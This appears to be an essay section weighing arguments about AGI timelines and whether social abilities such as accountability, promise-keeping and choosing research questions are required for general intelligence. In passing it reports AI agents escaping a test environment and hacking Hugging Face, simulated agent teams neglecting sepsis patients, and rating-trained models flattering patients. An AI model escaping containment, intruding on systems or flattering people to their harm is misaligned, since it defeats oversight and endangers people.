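Past forecasts give another reason to take short timelines seriously. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

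This record is a reason for caution about claims that an ability is decades away. But forecasts can be scored only on measurable outcomes, and developers find measurable tasks the easiest to train for. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which is better evidence of general usefulness than scores on such tasks because customers pay for many kinds of work. Still, a company can earn a great deal from models that write code, even if they never do social tasks such as chairing a meeting.

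### Objections that have little to do with social ability

Most of the well-known arguments against near-term AGI would be just as strong, or as weak, if models had perfect manners.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do the hard part of every problem a model solves. They choose the problem, the training data, the network architecture and the measure of success, so the model only has to adjust its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". A general intelligence would have to work out how to approach a problem that nobody had structured for it.

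Roitblat's clearest example is the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. Each domino covers two squares, and 62 squares remain. A computer could try every arrangement, but it is quicker to notice that a domino always covers one light square and one dark one, and that opposite corners have the same colour. The cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat says that models can repeat such insights once people have written about them but couldn't come up with one that nobody had published.

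Later results count against that prediction. An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a construction that was new to specialists, and Astra worked out the goals of games that came without instructions. The point about choosing still holds, because people decided that the conjecture was worth proving, and ARC Prize designed the games so that each had a goal to find.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the measurements because a high score can come from an ability other than the one being tested. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests that researchers study it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. Investigators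 found that Hans stopped tapping when his questioner unconsciously relaxed, so he was using a social skill, reading people, instead of arithmetic.

Other critics ask for qualities that don't depend on relationships with others. Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who also spoke to Musser, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language let them attempt an open-ended range of tasks. None of the three mentions promises or other minds as what decides whether a system has general intelligence.

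In *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”*, Gary Marcus complained that the models of 2025 could attempt almost anything but do very little reliably. He quoted a practical test for AGI from François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks. By this test, AGI has arrived when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models can't.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), Google's reliability test, is close to Chollet's test. It has 544 easy questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models still answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. But those five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

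Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with these than with text. An error such as miscounting the chairs in a photograph isn't a failure to understand people. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, though the examples may turn out to be mostly pictures. Google DeepMind's scheme for measuring AGI requires a system to match people in all ten of the faculties it covers, so poor perception could rule a model out even if its social skills were faultless.

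The exam doesn't show that models' social skills are faultless, because its short questions with agreed answers don't test whether a model remembers its promises or keeps colleagues informed.

### Twenty-three requirements

One recent argument against a quick route to AGI relies partly on social abilities. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 "constraints", or properties that any general intelligence would need. About eight concern other people, including social intelligence, productive disagreement, passing knowledge down through generations, and dealing with others whose interests differ from your own. The rest range from causal reasoning to having a body.

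Bakshi argues that these constraints belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another. Bakshi models this claim on philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that economics doesn't reduce to physics. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer, so no law of physics picks out exactly the things that are money. Similarly, nothing about how a network represents cause and effect amounts to taking part in an institution. Bakshi concludes that no single advance will produce AGI, and neither will more scaling alone.

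The constraints may well be different, but that alone doesn't establish the conclusion. One training method could improve both a model's causal reasoning and its bargaining without either being a form of the other, just as one school can teach both physics and economics even though economics doesn't reduce to physics. Whether one method does improve both is a question about training, and Bakshi also offers evidence on this. Gains from reinforcement learning often fail to carry over to unfamiliar domains. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, but similar models scored about 20% or lower on a new version.

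Astra's score of 99.9% on the third version weakens the example, although all three versions test a narrow range of abilities. Bakshi also says that a single innovation would refute the general claim if it produced clear gains on three constraints at two or more levels, which researchers can test without settling the philosophy.

Bakshi is more cautious about the social constraints than the paper's title suggests. Bakshi admits that the paper defends the need for causal reasoning better than the need for social intelligence, which people certainly have but other kinds of general intelligence might not need. The paper leaves open whether models must live among others, with reputations and alliances, or can learn enough from descriptions of such a life. Bakshi doesn't call AGI impossible or predict when it might come. So the paper gives a reason to test social abilities separately, but only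 a weak reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

### Work that nobody can mark

A better argument for a slower path starts from the difference between tasks with checkable results and tasks without them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

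METR's latest tests support them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, in *TASTE*, models did worse than people at predicting experts' verdicts on research proposals.

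This weakness has two explanations, and only one is about social ability. Collins would say that an evaluation is useful if the people who work on evaluations find it useful, and that a model outside their community can't share their judgement. The other explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a quick, clear score, which open-ended work doesn't provide.

It should be possible to test whether slow feedback or Collins's account better explains where models do badly. Some questions take years to answer but have answers that don't depend on any community's opinion, such as which of two drugs will prove safer over a decade. Researchers could give models and experts the information available ten years ago, on drugs the models haven't read about, and see who chooses better. If models do as badly on these questions as on METR's evaluations, slow feedback is probably the cause. If they do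 well on them and badly only where experts are the judges, Collins has the better explanation.

The AI companies' own work is the nearest thing to a test of AI in a real job, and the reports conflict. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. Earlier that month, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

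DeepMind's two statements may be compatible. If each advance is harder than the one before, a lab might need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. The 88% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the people were doing. Some may have corrected the model's mistakes, and some may have told it what the team had decided in conversation. Others may have been involved because the company wanted a person to be responsible for each change, in which case the figure partly measures status rather than skill.

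Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that how fast AI changes the world will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. This is a different kind of social argument, since it concerns how quickly organisations can adapt, for example how quickly a hospital can rewrite its procedures. It would hold even if the model had better social skills than any of the hospital's staff.

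### Where missing social ability would slow things down

Suppose a research group spends 80% of its time on work that a computer can check, and 20% on choosing questions, persuading funders and agreeing who does what. If models make the checkable work *s* times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole group becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*).

With *s* = 10, the group works about 3.6 times as fast. Because people still have to talk to funders, the group can never work more than 5 times as fast, however large *s* becomes. But if *s* stays at 10 and models also halve the time that the other 20% takes, the group works 1/(0.1 + 0.08), or about 5.6, times as fast, so a modest improvement in the social tasks would help more than unlimited speed at everything else.

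The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows how a lack of social ability could matter a great deal without stopping research. Even the slower group does three and a half years of research in one year.

The lack would probably do the most harm in choosing questions, since a wrong choice wastes all the fast work that follows. Only a community can judge that choice, at least until the results come in. If models stay poor at choosing questions, people will go on directing research and models will carry it out, which is roughly how Brockman describes programming at OpenAI. He says engineers there are turning into managers who supply "the vision, the judgment, the feedback".

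Managing people would be harder for a model than being managed by them. A manager has to notice, without being asked, that the warehouse staff need to know about a change the sales team agreed to yesterday. The agents in the simulated house often failed at this, though they were older models and the tasks were chosen to be hard. Naming a safety lead largely fixed the teams of agents that had neglected sepsis patients, so assigning responsibilities more clearly may be part of the remedy.

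The outlook for language models in negotiation depends on whether the parties will meet again. A single sale ends in a price, which developers can use as a training target, and GPT-5 was already better than people at planning how to give characters particular beliefs. A supplier who expects to deal with you for ten years also wants to know whether you keep your promises. How reliably agents do so varies enormously between models and between games, and a supplier who has been let down once will ask to deal with a person.

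Teaching is a case where a lack of standing might itself lower a model's performance. A tutor's explanations can be tested, though slowly, by checking what pupils remember next term. But some pupils do their homework because they don't want to disappoint their teacher. If they don't care what a model thinks of them, they will do less homework for a model that gives the same explanations. So the lack of standing described in the status claim could limit what models achieve, through the attitudes of the people they work with. This effect is easy to measure, but it may be small, or fade as children grow up with such tutors.

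Care work poses both social and physical difficulties for a language model. People tend to prefer flattering advice, so a model trained on patients' ratings may please patients but harm them. Nurses also spend much of their day lifting, washing and dressing people, which a model can't do without robotics, whatever its social abilities.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definition of AGI favours economic productivity over values such as care, responsibility and social knowledge. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a model could qualify while remaining bad at most of the jobs above, as long as it did well enough at other work.

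### Whether the name matters

Suppose that in a few years, AI systems design most new drugs and prove most new theorems. They choose good problems and work well in unfamiliar situations. But nobody can blame them for anything or hold them to a promise, and when they work with people, somebody has to keep reminding them who needs to know what. ARC Prize might call them AGI if they could learn each new skill as fast as a person. Fenoglio would say that the question of whether they are AGI rests on a mistake.

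Very little of practical importance depends on who is right. The drugs would work just as well, and chemists would still need to find other work. AI agents can also do harm whether or not they count as responsible speakers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and says announcing it would have no significance.

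The term "AGI" has consequences where people have written it into agreements. Stratechery's interviewer remarked that the definition of AGI had been a fraught matter for OpenAI until the definition came out of the company's contract with Microsoft. Walsh thinks that OpenAI still needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Anyone who drafts a contract or law around the term should say which abilities it covers and whether accountability is among them, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

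The name could also mislead people into giving a system a job that needs standing. A hospital board that hears "as intelligent as a person" may think the system can replace its chief pharmacist. The board needs to know how often the system is wrong about medicines, whether it will warn a ward without being asked, and who will be accountable to the patient. A model could be excellent on medicines but hopeless at giving unprompted warnings, and the hospital has to arrange who is accountable.
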